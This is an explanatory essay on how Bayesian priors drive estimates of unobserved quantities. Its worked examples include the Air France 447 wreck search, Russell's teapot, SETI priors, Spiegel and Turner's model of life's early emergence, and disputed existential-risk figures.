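# How priors determine conclusions about unobserved quantities, including existential risk estimates

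## What a prior does when evidence is missing

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Both terms come from Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and provides a rule for updating them on new evidence. When evidence is plentiful, the prior has little effect on the posterior. But the prior can determine most or all of the answer when people estimate the probability of something nobody has seen, such as life on other planets, an all-out nuclear war, or human extinction.

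Suppose Anna gives a claim a probability of 1% and Ben gives it 30%, and neither has any data to show the other. Unless one of them notices something new while they argue, both should keep their original estimates.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Anna's 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Ben's 30% is odds of 3 to 7. Then:

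posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If a piece of evidence is ten times more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, Anna's odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, raising her probability from 1% to about 9%. Ben's odds go from 3:7 to 30:7, raising his from 30% to about 81%. If the evidence is equally probable either way, their odds are multiplied by 1, so Anna stays at 1% and Ben at 30%, however striking the evidence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the general principle: if new evidence cannot distinguish between two possibilities, someone who was twice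 as confident in one as in the other should stay twice as confident.

In 1915 Einstein became more confident in general relativity without making a new observation. He had worked out that the theory implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. Philosophers still argue over how to reconcile this with the rule that only new evidence should change a belief. The usual answer is that the derivation itself was what he learned. So Ben could give Anna a reason to change her confidence in the claim without new observations, by showing that it implies a known fact that its rival leaves unexplained.

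### Three things people mean by "no evidence"

The blogger Scott Alexander complains in *The Phrase “No Evidence” Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication* (2021) that journalists use “no evidence” to describe both plausible ideas that nobody has checked and falsehoods that researchers have refuted. He is right, and a third case between these two causes at least as much trouble.

When nobody has looked for evidence, there is no observation to update on, so the prior stays the same. Alexander's example is Henry VIII's spleen. Probably nobody ever checked whether the king had one, but everyone is rightly sure that he did.

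When nobody has studied a question, the estimate should stay at the prior. Failing to do this did damage in the first weeks of 2020. According to Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, people worried that the new coronavirus could pass from person to person, and doctors, finding that nobody had studied the question, told everyone to relax because there was no evidence of it. But the prior for such transmission was high. On 14 January, the World Health Organization's technical lead said it would not be surprising, given experience with SARS, MERS and other respiratory pathogens (WHO, 2020). On 22 January, a WHO mission reported evidence of it. A day later, WHO's committee treated it as a fact in the *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) and cited a preliminary estimate that each case infected 1.4 to 2.5 others.

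Alexander's version slightly simplifies the real episode. WHO's original notice of 12 January, *Novel Coronavirus* (2020), reported "no clear evidence of human to human transmission" and no infections among health workers. Science Chronicle (2020) reported that the authorities had identified 763 close contacts for monitoring, so someone had started to look for transmission. Suppose a reader initially put the probability that the virus spread between people at 60%, and thought that, if it did, early monitoring had a one in four chance of finding a clear case by then. (Both numbers are invented.) The lack of clear evidence would then lower the reader's estimate to about 53%. To lower it to 5%, the reader would have to believe that a few days of contact tracing had about a 96% chance of finding a clear case if the virus did spread between people.

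A search that could not have detected something provides no evidence about whether it exists. In *Is There a God?*, Bertrand Russell (1952) imagined claiming that a china teapot, too small for the most powerful telescopes to reveal, orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars. Because of its size, an empty photograph of the sky is equally probable with or without the teapot, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The combined ratio for a thousand nights of empty photographs is also 1, so they leave the prior unchanged.

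People are right to disbelieve in the teapot, but their disbelief comes entirely from the prior, because nobody in 1952 had put anything into orbit and china teapots do not form by themselves in space. Russell was criticizing believers who argue that a claim deserves respect because nobody can disprove it. He was right, since a likelihood ratio of 1 cannot raise a low prior. It cannot lower a high one either, so someone who rejects an untestable claim because "the searches found nothing" has given the wrong reason. The accurate reason is that they thought the claim very unlikely to begin with. That is a good reason, but it raises the question of where their prior came from.

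Suppose someone searches with a method that has a 90% chance of detecting the thing if it is there and never raises a false alarm. The search comes back empty 10% of the time if the thing is there and every time if it is not, so an empty result has a likelihood ratio of 1:10. That result lowers Ben's odds from 3:7 to 3:70, which reduces his probability from 30% to about 4%. Anna's probability falls from 1% to 0.1%. The empty search is evidence of absence, so the proverb that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence does not apply here.

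The strength of evidence from an absence of reports depends on how much of the population responded. *Missing data as data* (2022) gives the example of a city survey in which no respondent reports a burglary, which is stronger evidence that there were none if 99% of the population answered than if 10% did. Suppose Ben assigns a 30% probability to there having been exactly one burglary victim and 70% to there having been none. If a random 10% of residents answer and none of them reports a burglary, his probability that there was a victim falls to 28%. If 99% answer and none reports one, it falls below 0.5%.

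Scientific studies are often nearer the 10% end than their headlines suggest. In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) reminds biologists that a statistically non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent, and recommends likelihood ratios and Bayes factors for arguing that it is. In *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, Alexander gives the example of a newspaper story reporting "no evidence" that a new coronavirus variant was less lethal. After the study behind that story, the consensus probability of lower lethality on the forecasting site Metaculus fell only from 72% to 63%, a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 1.5 against. It later rose to 80%.

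### When nobody knows how good the search was

The main practical difficulty is telling a good search from a useless one. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard, and two years of searching failed to find the wreck. The French investigators then brought in a team of search analysts, who describe their work in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014). The team began with a map of prior probabilities and updated it for each failed search, using the posterior from one as the prior for the next. For every possible location, they multiplied the probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the map so that its probabilities added up to 1.

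The team put the sonar searches' probability of detecting the wreckage, if it was in the area searched, at 0.9. In the other main undersea search, ships had listened for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders. The team put the probability of detection for that search at 0.77, after allowing for the chance that the crash had destroyed the beacons. If an area held 30% of the probability and the ships heard nothing there, its share would fall to about 9%.

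Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, within a week of starting the new search, in water that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators connected one recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, and it made no sound. Very likely neither beacon had ever worked. If so, the listening search would have heard nothing wherever the wreck was, and the 30% should have stayed at 30%. The team had been uneasy enough to draw a second map that assumed the beacons were dead, and the wreck lies in a high-probability area on that map. They write that, with hindsight, they should have estimated beacon failure and the wreck's location jointly.

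Stone and colleagues handled an earlier failure more cautiously. Aircraft and ships had found no debris for almost six days, which seemed odd for an effective surface search, so the team gave a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. The chance of finding nothing, if the thing is there, is the chance that the search was ineffective plus the chance that it worked times its miss rate. If the search with 90% detection is given the same 70% chance of being ineffective, the figure is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. Ben's 30% then falls to 24%, whereas it would have fallen to 4% if he had fully trusted the search.

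### Why shared data usually bring people together

Given enough evidence, Anna and Ben should nearly agree. The table shows how confident each of them is in the claim as evidence for it accumulates.

| Combined likelihood ratio | Anna | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| 10 | 9% | 81% | 72 |
| 100 | 50% | 98% | 47 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.8% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.98% | 1 |

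The gap between Anna and Ben, measured in percentage points, widens a lot before it narrows. Ben's odds stay about 42 times Anna's all the way down the table, because Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same number. Near certainty, a factor of 42 is the difference between 99% and 99.98%, but in the middle of the scale it can be the difference between 10% and 82%. So two sensible people can look at the same decent evidence, update correctly, and end up further apart in percentage points than before.

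Statisticians say that the priors "wash out". *Essays on Learning and Induction* states this formally. If two Bayesians' priors give probability zero to the same events, each can be certain that their posteriors will merge as shared information accumulates. This result helps Anna and Ben with a particular claim only if two conditions hold.

The data must discriminate between the hypotheses, and a large amount of data that doesn't, like the thousand nights of empty sky, is no substitute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if some possible observation is more likely under one than under the other. Evidence that discriminates weakly can still be enough, but it takes more of it. Anna needs three independent pieces of evidence to get past 90% if each has a likelihood ratio of 10, and 72 if each has a ratio of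 1.1. The pieces must be independent because hearing one argument from ten people is not ten pieces of evidence.

The other condition is that no prior may be zero. Zero times anything is zero, so a third person who starts at 0% will still be at 0% after the bottom row of the table. Someone who starts at 100% will not move either. A prior for a quantity can include a zero by accident, if it assigns no probability to values above a maximum that seemed generous when it was chosen.

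Anna and Ben also have to agree on the likelihoods, as they do in the table. If Anna thinks a finding is ten times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, and Ben thinks it is equally probable either way, the finding will change only her estimate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard worry that convergence on the truth may take too long, and it describes coherent priors under which seeing a hundred black ravens gives no reason to expect the next one to be black. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors? (2025)* proposes to judge priors by whether the posteriors they lead to converge on the truth. That would rule out some perverse priors, but it would be much less help to someone who needs an estimate now on a question where little new data is expected.

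### The kinds of quantity that nobody has observed

An unobserved quantity here means a rate, a number or a one-off outcome of which nobody has recorded an instance. The yearly chance of an all-out nuclear war is a rate with no recorded event. Each year without one is still evidence about the rate, but it is weak evidence, because such a year is 99% probable if the yearly chance is 1% and 99.9% probable if it is 0.1%. The number of other inhabited planets in the galaxy has a definite value today, and a good enough search could find it.

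Whether advanced AI will lead to human extinction is a one-off future outcome, so there are no repeats to count, and there is nothing yet to search for. The crash of Flight 447 also happened only once. Stone and colleagues point out that nobody can rerun it a thousand times and record where the aircraft lands each time, so any probability for its position has to be a degree of belief. But they had indirect evidence, meaning observations of something else that are more probable under one hypothesis about the event than under another. In nine earlier accidents in which crews lost control at cruising altitude, every aircraft had come down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. Direct evidence would be recorded instances of the event itself, or recorded occasions when it could have happened but did not.

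Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. There is no record of either, and people disagree about how much indirect evidence present AI systems provide. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. The fallacy is to conclude that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of it, for arguing that nobody can foresee the effects of such a technology and that extinction is only one distant possibility among many. Alexander is right about the logic, since ignorance has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot reduce 33% to zero. But he also says that a statement should get 50% if we are totally uncertain about it, and Bayes' rule does not supply that number either. Three mutually exclusive answers to a question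 cannot each have a 50% chance of being true, however little we know about them.

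## Choosing a prior for a quantity nobody has observed

Bayes' rule requires a prior but does not provide one. A doctor estimating whether a patient has a disease can start from how common the disease is. A quantity with no recorded instances has no such base rate, and for more than three centuries philosophers and statisticians have looked for a rule that sets a prior from ignorance alone. They have found several, but two of these rules can give answers that differ by a factor of millions on the same question with the same data, so anyone who uses one should know what it assumes.

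### Equal shares

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, under which someone with no grounds for preferring any one of several outcomes should believe in each equally (John Norton, *Ignorance and Indifference*, 2008). The economist John Maynard Keynes named it in 1921, but *Indifference* (1989), by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, traces the idea to a 1678 note in which Leibniz claimed that metaphysics could prove it.

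With *n* possible outcomes, each gets a probability of 1/*n*. For a quantity that can lie anywhere between *a* and *b*, the same idea produces the uniform prior, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal length. Its density (the curve whose area over an interval is the probability of that interval) has a constant height of 1/(*b* − *a*).

The principle has had successes. In the eighteenth century Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor will cross a line, if the floor is ruled with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. He treated every angle and every distance from the nearest line as equally probable and got 1/π, or about 32%. People have since tested this with many needle drops, and their results agree with his.

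Van Fraassen shows that a different prior would have given the wrong answer. Someone could assume that all values of how far the needle reaches towards the line are equally probable, rather than all angles. This also sounds like ignorance, and it gives 25%. There is a good argument for Buffon's prior, because the answer shouldn't depend on which way the lines run, and only the uniform prior on angles stays the same when the floor turns. But it was dropping needles that settled the question, and no such test is possible for a quantity nobody has observed.

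Dice can also mislead people here, because we know a lot about them. We know that a die is a cube of even density and that a throw scrambles its orientation, so we give each face a probability of one in six. Norton distinguishes this physical symmetry from a mere lack of reasons to favor any outcome, and says that physical symmetry is the more reliable guide in such cases.

### How many outcomes there are

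Keynes imagined a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. With no further information, the principle of indifference treats the three as equally likely, so the probability that he comes from France is one in three. If we describe the same possibilities as "France or the British Isles", that probability becomes one in two, even though we have learned nothing new about the man.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander discusses two popular rules for choosing such a prior. His own rule assigns 50% under total uncertainty, as with the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" He rejects the other rule, which assigns 1% to an outcome if it is one of a hundred possibilities. Suppose a hundred-mile alien starship is approaching Earth. The aliens might be missionaries or scientists, they might want to buy uranium, or they might have died long ago. If killing everyone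 is one item on a list of a hundred, the rule gives it a 1% chance, but listing more than two hundred possibilities would lower that below 0.5%.

Alexander is right to reject this, because the result depends on how someone wrote the list, not on anything about the ship. If we keep the 99 harmless stories but divide "the aliens kill everyone" into 99 versions by weapon and motive, the chance of death rises from 1% to 50%.

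He objects that the items on the list are not equally specific or equally likely. This objection also applies to the 50% rule, since "the ship kills everyone" and "the ship does anything else" are not equally specific either. Both rules apply the principle of indifference, one to a hundred possibilities and the other to two.

The 50% rule also fails on its own example. If "bloxors are greeblic" gets 50%, then "bloxors are greeblic and florpish" should get 50% too, because we are just as ignorant about it. Together, these probabilities imply that if bloxors are greeblic, they are certain to be florpish, even though we know nothing about bloxors.

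Each rule has a proper use. If a stranger asks a yes-or-no question and could just as easily have asked the opposite, 50% is right. If somebody sells a hundred identical lottery tickets, 1% is right for each. In both cases, the way the question or list came about justifies equal probabilities. Alexander is right that people who commit the safe uncertainty fallacy need an argument for their low number, but people who say 50% need one too.

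Some philosophers still defend the principle. Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, relies on the intuition that confidence in any one outcome should fall as the number of outcomes grows. That seems right when the added outcomes are new possibilities, such as a 101st ticket in the lottery, but not when someone has only split an existing possibility in two.

### Which scale to be indifferent on

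When a quantity varies continuously, the choice of scale causes the same trouble. In van Fraassen's standard example, a factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that a cube has an edge under 1 cm. A uniform prior on edge length gives 1/2. The same cubes have faces of up to 4 square cm, and a cube with an edge under 1 cm has faces under 1 square cm, so a uniform prior on area gives 1/4. A uniform prior on volume gives 1/8.

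Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so the average wait for it is between 10 and 1,000 years. A uniform prior on the yearly chance gives a 91% probability that this chance is above 1 in 100, while a uniform prior on the waiting time gives 9%.

The log-uniform prior gives 50% on both scales. Its density is proportional to 1/*x*, so it gives equal probability to each factor of ten. If the choice of unit is irrelevant, switching from years to months should not change any of the probabilities, and the log-uniform prior is the only one that meets this condition for every change of unit. It also resolves the cube factory problem, provided that the range excludes zero. If edges run from 1 to 3 cm, the chance of an edge under 2 cm is 63% whether one works with length, area or volume.

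But log-uniform priors can still conflict when the same unknown is described in different ways. If a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, a log-uniform prior on water's share of the total gives a 27% chance that at least half of it is water. A log-uniform prior on the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. Van Fraassen credits the philosopher Peter Milne with showing this. A log-uniform prior stays log-uniform when the quantity is multiplied by a constant or raised to a power, but converting between a share and a ratio also involves subtraction, which doesn't preserve it.

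A probability has no unit, so the argument from units doesn't support a log-uniform prior on it. Estimators usually choose that prior because they don't know even the probability's order of magnitude. That can be a good reason, but they need to justify the claim that they know so little.

### Jeffreys, Haldane and simplicity

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys looked for a recipe that would give the same answer on every scale. His prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply one observation can distinguish between neighboring values of the quantity. For the probability *p* of success in a yes-or-no trial, this gives

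density ∝ 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*))

which is a bowl, high near 0 and 1 and lowest in the middle. Someone who follows the recipe on *p*, on the odds or on the logarithm of *p* will end up with the same probabilities, so it escapes the cube factory. What it treats as ignorance is equal probability for ranges that an experiment could tell apart equally well.

This method requires specifying an experiment, because the prior depends on how the trials are run. The formula above assumes that someone runs a fixed number of trials and counts the successes. If they instead continue until the first success, the same method gives 1/(*p*√(1 − *p*)), which rises far more steeply near zero. For an event that has never happened, the experiment is imaginary, so no actual design determines which of the two priors to use.

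The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a steeper bowl in 1932:

density ∝ 1/(*p*(1 − *p*))

Haldane's prior is flat in the logarithm of the odds. *Do SETI optimists have a fine-tuning problem?* (Kipping and Lewis, 2025) recounts an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes that shows why a prior might be bowl-shaped, with most of its weight near 0 and 1. If an unknown chemical is added to many beakers of water, it will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in hardly any. It would dissolve in half of them only if its properties were so close to a threshold that small temperature differences between the beakers decided the outcome. This argument works well for many near-identical cases governed by one unknown law, but not for coins. Haldane's formula also has infinite area under it, so it is a probability distribution only if it is cut off short of 0 and 1.

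Other priors favor simple hypotheses. In the version that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, a hypothesis gets a weight of 2 to the power −*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates its predictions. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts about a thousand times less probable. This prior represents ignorance by giving programs of the same length the same weight.

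A simplicity prior correctly penalizes added detail. A story with an added detail can never be more probable than the story without it, which people who invent elaborate futures often forget. But this theorem of probability only compares a claim with a more detailed version of itself. A simplicity prior also ranks rival hypotheses, and that ranking depends on the programming language used to describe them. Switching languages can add a fixed number of bits to one hypothesis and not to another, and 20 bits changes their relative probability by a factor of about a million. This effect becomes negligible with plenty of data. Nobody can compute *K* in general, so in practice people judge simplicity by intuition.

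### One unknown probability, worked through

Suppose all anyone will say about an event's probability *p* is that it lies between one in a million and 1.

Under a uniform prior, the mean and median of *p* are both 0.5. The probability of a one-off event is the mean of *p*. If *p* is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the chance that the event happens is the average of the two, about 5%.

The log-uniform prior has density *c*/*p*. The area under it must equal 1, so *c* is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of a million, or about 1/13.8. The mean is the integral of *p* times the density. The *p*'s cancel, leaving *c* times the width of the range. That width is almost 1, so the mean is about 1/13.8, or 7.2%. The median is halfway between the bounds on the logarithmic scale, at one in a thousand, or 0.1%.

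If we lower the floor from one in a million to one in a trillion without any new data, the mean falls to 3.6%, because the natural logarithm of a trillion is 27.6. The median falls to one in a million.

The table adds the Jeffreys and Haldane priors. (For Haldane's, the ceiling has to be slightly below 1, and the table uses one minus a millionth.)

| Prior on *p* | Mean | Median | Chance that *p* is under 0.1% | Chance that *p* is over 10% |
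|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 50% | 2% | 80% |
| Haldane | 50% | 50% | 25% | 58% |
| Log-uniform | 7.2% | 0.1% | 50% | 17% |
| Log-uniform, floor of one in a trillion | 3.6% | 0.0001% | 75% | 8% |

Someone who adopts the uniform prior because they know nothing about *p* is 99.9% sure that *p* is above one in a thousand, which is a strong opinion that they probably don't realize they hold.

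The log-uniform prior also builds in a strong assumption. Applying it with the same bounds to the probability that the event does *not* happen raises the chance that it does happen from about 7% to about 93%. Putting a log-uniform prior on the chance of a catastrophe therefore assumes that the catastrophe, rather than its absence, is the outcome that might be extremely rare. This assumption may well be sensible, but it largely determines the estimate.

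The mean depends mostly on the upper bound, though people tend to argue about the lower one. Making the floor a million times lower only halved the mean. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 10%, with the floor back at one in a million, cuts the mean from 7.2% to 0.87%. About nine tenths of the original mean comes from probabilities between 10% and 100%.

### Two priors for other civilizations

Astronomers who think about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have faced an extreme form of these problems. They know roughly how many planets there are, but not how likely intelligent life is to evolve on one. The probability could be one in a hundred, or a decimal with a billion zeros before the first nonzero digit.

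Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, starts from a problem with the log-uniform prior. Nobody knows where to put its floor, the lowest frequency it allows. As the floor drops, the prior probability of an inhabited universe shrinks towards zero. It never reaches zero, but it eventually becomes too small for any evidence to overcome. Lacki imagines a survey of ten billion planets that reports one civilization, with a one in ten billion chance that the report is a mistake. If the floor is a decimal with 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, someone using the log-uniform prior would still give a probability of only about 10⁻⁹⁰ that intelligence is common enough to explain the report, and would always consider fraud or hallucination more likely.

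His alternative comes from asking why estimates differ so much. Suppose intelligence requires *N* independent conditions, each with a probability of 1/2. Then the probability is 2 to the power −*N*, which is about one in a thousand for ten conditions and 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred. If nobody knows the order of magnitude of *N*, the prior should be flat in the logarithm of *N*, and therefore flat in the logarithm of the logarithm of the probability. To keep the formula finite when *p* is 1, Lacki makes the prior flat in

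ln(1 − ln *p*)

For a floor, he uses the number of possible genome sequences, which gives a decimal with about 1.7 billion zeros. With some 5 × 10²⁰ rocky planets in the observable universe, the chance that *p* is high enough for at least one other planet to have produced intelligence is roughly

ln(1 + ln(5 × 10²⁰)) / ln(1 + 4 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9/22.1 ≈ 18%

A log-uniform prior with the same floor and the same planets gives about 1 in 84 million. Lacki's figure ranges from 1.4% to 47% under other choices of the floor and of the number of places where intelligence could start.

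I find his reason for using the log log prior more convincing than the number he gets from it. He explains that an unknown number of requirements would make this scale the natural one, while most users of the log-uniform prior don't give a mechanism for theirs. The log log prior is also much less sensitive to the floor. In the worked example, it gives a mean of 22% with a floor of one in a million and 18% with a floor of one in a trillion. But the 18% for aliens still reflects the choice of prior, and someone equally unsure of the order of magnitude of the order of magnitude of *N* could take yet another logarithm.

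Kipping and Lewis put the log-uniform prior somewhere else. They treat the galaxy as a set of seats that a civilization could occupy. Civilizations appear in empty seats at one rate and die out of occupied seats at another. When births balance deaths, the occupied fraction *F* is

*F* = λ/(1 + λ)

where λ is the birth rate per empty seat divided by the death rate per occupied seat. They know nothing about λ, which is a ratio of two rates, so they make it log-uniform. The prior on *F* then turns out to be Haldane's, with its probability heaped up at empty and at full. If λ can be anything from one in a million to a million, there is a one in three chance that fewer than 1% of seats are taken, a one in three chance that more than 99% are, and only a 16% chance that the fraction lies between 10% and 90%.

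They then use observations to argue that a full galaxy looks wrong, because nobody has found any sign of other technology and Earth itself had none for almost all of its history. That leaves a nearly empty galaxy or a narrow band between empty and full. They conclude that people who expect SETI to succeed are relying on a fine-tuned value of λ. They think the galaxy could still be full of life in general, as opposed to technological life.

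The derivation is correct, and it gives Haldane's bowl-shaped prior a mechanism it had lacked. How discouraging the result should be depends on the bounds on λ. The prior's two heaps are equal only if λ can range as many orders of magnitude above 1 as below it. The paper mentions 10⁻³⁰ as a value compatible with everything we know. If λ runs from there to 1,000, the nearly empty case has a probability of 85% and the nearly full case 3%, before any observations of the sky. The paper also shows that a different starting scale for λ gives the Jeffreys prior, but finds no clear reason to favor it.

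### Norton's objection

Norton thinks this search is a mistake, because no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. In the example of the man from France, Ireland or Great Britain, someone who knows nothing has no more reason to believe "France" than "the British Isles", and no more reason to believe "Ireland" than "Great Britain" or "France". So they should believe all four equally. Probabilities can't do this, because the probability of "the British Isles" must be the sum of the probabilities of "Ireland" and "Great Britain". Most people conclude that the principle of indifference fails, but Norton keeps the principle and drops the requirement that degrees of belief add up. In his account, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every claim that is neither certainly true nor certainly false.

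Choosing a better scale won't solve this problem. Norton considers a quantity known only to lie between 0 and 1, and finds a family of ways to relabel its values without changing the description of the problem. An ignorant person's beliefs should stay the same under each relabeling, but Norton proves that no probability distribution can stay the same under even two of them.

In *Cosmic Confusions* (2010), Norton adds that probabilities don't distinguish having no evidence for a claim from having evidence against it. Anna may give something 1% because she has excellent reasons to think it false, or because it is one of a hundred options and she has no idea which is right. Adding up probabilities of the second kind turns ignorance into confidence, which Norton calls the inductive disjunctive fallacy. The list-writer with the starship commits this fallacy by starting with no opinion on any of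 the 99 harmless stories and ending up 99% sure that the ship is harmless.

Jaynes replied that "complete ignorance" is too vague to define a mathematical problem. If we specify which changes to the problem make no difference, such as a change of units, his method can often derive a prior. Norton calls this reply circular because it dismisses the hard cases on the grounds that the method can't handle them. The statisticians Kass and Wasserman more modestly suggest using scientific judgment to choose a way of dividing up the outcomes that is meaningful for the problem. Other Bayesians represent ignorance with a set of priors instead of one.

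Norton seems to me right about ignorance, and the modest Bayesians seem right about what to do next. Someone who has to decide whether to evacuate a city before the starship arrives can't calculate an expected loss from a state of mind that treats "it kills us", "it doesn't" and every other claim about the ship identically. They have to add an assumption to get a number, so they can't call the result neutral.

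### Writing the prior down

Since every prior assumes something, an estimator should write the assumptions where other people can attack them.

1. Say exactly what the quantity is, including the time period, and what counts as its happening. If the prior gives equal shares to a list of outcomes, say who drew up the list and why its items are comparable.
2. State the scale and the reason for it. An irrelevant unit is a reason for a log-uniform prior, and an unknown number of requirements is a reason for Lacki's. Many similar cases under one unknown law are a reason for Haldane's. "We know nothing" isn't a reason for any of them.
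3. State the floor and the ceiling, with a reason for each. Check the floor by imagining the best evidence anyone could realistically produce, and asking whether it would change the estimate.
4. Work out the mean and the median. Then change the scale and each bound, one at a time, to something a reasonable critic might prefer, and report what happens.

Suppose an engineer is estimating the probability that a new industrial process will cause a disaster. She picks a log-uniform prior because she doesn't know the order of magnitude. She sets the floor at one in a million because she doubts that her analysis is more reliable than that. She sets the ceiling at 10% because a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, and she thinks the second would catch at least nine failures in ten. The mean of her prior is 0.87%. If a critic lowers the floor to one in a trillion, the mean falls to 0.4%. Another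 critic keeps her floor but doesn't believe in the second safeguard, so he raises the ceiling to 100% and gets a mean of 7.2%. The ceiling affects the mean much more than the floor does here, so the engineer should spend her time studying the second safeguard rather than refining the floor.

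## Checking whether the data moved the estimate

A posterior looks like a finding even when it is almost the same as the prior. An old argument about life on other planets shows how to check whether the data changed the estimate. The argument is that life appeared early in Earth's history, so it probably arises easily wherever conditions are right.

*The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) collects the dates for early life on Earth. Zircon crystals show that Earth had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest undisputed fossils, microbes in Western Australian rock, are about 3.5 billion years old, and carbon trapped in some zircons may be a trace of life from 4.1 billion years ago. So life took at most about 940 million years to start, and perhaps 300 million or less, while intelligent life took about 4.4 billion years to appear.

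### A model of the early start

The astrophysicists Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, turned this argument into a calculation. They assume that life arises on a young Earth-like planet at a constant rate λ, measured in events per billion years. The chemistry is surely more complicated, but nobody knows enough about it to justify a more detailed model. With a constant rate, the chance that life has arisen after *t* billion years of suitable conditions is

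1 − e^(−λ*t*)

If λ is 1, about 63% of such planets have life after a billion years. If λ is 0.001, about 0.1% do.

The model then needs a time window. In Spiegel and Turner's "optimistic" case, Earth became suitable for life 0.5 billion years after it formed and had life by 0.7 billion years, so life took at most 0.2 billion years to start.

Life also had to start early enough for observers, creatures who can ask about their origins, to evolve. The optimistic case assumes that this takes at least 1 billion years from the first organisms. Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so if life had started more than 3.5 billion years after Earth formed, there would be no observers yet. That leaves a window of 3 billion years in which life could have started. Ignoring this limit would produce a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes would have left nobody to record them.

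So the likelihood is the answer to a narrower question. Among planets where life started in time for observers, on what fraction did it start as early as it did here? If Δ*t*₁ is the time life took at most and Δ*t*₂ is the whole window, then

P(data | λ) = (1 − e^(−λΔ*t*₁)) / (1 − e^(−λΔ*t*₂))

If the likelihood were only the numerator of this formula, it would shrink to zero as λ fell, and our existence would be enough to refute very low rates. The denominator removes that inference by accounting for the fact that any observer will be on an inhabited planet, even if the universe has only one.

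### Where the likelihood is flat

When λ is very high, the numerator and denominator are both close to 1, so the likelihood is also close to 1. When λ is very low, the likelihood approaches Δ*t*₁/Δ*t*₂, which is 0.2/3, or 1 in 15. This is because, if life hardly ever arises but did arise once within the window, it is equally likely to have arisen at any point in the window, and the first 0.2 billion years are a fifteenth of the window.

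A rate of 100 per billion years makes Earth's early start practically certain, while a rate of 10⁻⁶ per billion years gives it a probability of 6.7%. The likelihood ratio between them is 15. But a rate of 10⁻²⁰ also gives 6.7%, so the early start is no reason to prefer 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²⁰. The likelihood is flat at both very low and very high rates. Within each of these ranges, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a constant, so the posterior keeps the prior's shape. The data change that shape only at rates between roughly 0.1 and 20 per billion years.

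The ratio of 15 depends on the dates assumed. Spiegel and Turner include a hypothetical case in which life started within 10 million years, which raises the ratio to 300, though they stress that there is no direct evidence for such a quick start. In one of their conservative cases, the first evidence of life comes 0.8 billion years into the window, and evolution takes 3.1 billion years, which leaves a window of 0.9 billion years. The ratio is then 1.1, and we learn almost nothing from life's early start, because if life had started later, nobody would be here to notice.

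### One set of data and three priors

Spiegel and Turner combined this likelihood with three priors on λ, each with an upper limit of 1,000 per billion years. The priors are uniform in λ, log-uniform in λ, and uniform in 1/λ, the average wait for life to arise. The last two also have a lower limit of 0.001 per billion years. The table gives the probability that λ is below 1 per billion years in the optimistic case.

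| Prior | Before the data | After the data | Factor by which the odds fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in λ | 0.1% | 0.01% | 8 |
| Log-uniform | 50% | 9% | 10 |
| Uniform in 1/λ | 99.9% | 99.4% | 6 |

(Spiegel and Turner give about 12% for the log-uniform prior. Integrating their formula with their stated values gives 9%.)

Someone who used the first prior would conclude that life arises easily, and someone who used the third would conclude that it doesn't, but both conclusions would come from the prior rather than the data. Only the log-uniform prior leaves the question open enough for life's early start to noticeably change the estimate.

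Spiegel and Turner describe the other two posteriors as completely insensitive to the data. This is true of the curves they plot, but the last column shows that the odds moved by a similar factor in all three cases, which means the evidence was about equally strong in each. With the first and third priors, it was far too weak to overcome starting odds of about a thousand to one.

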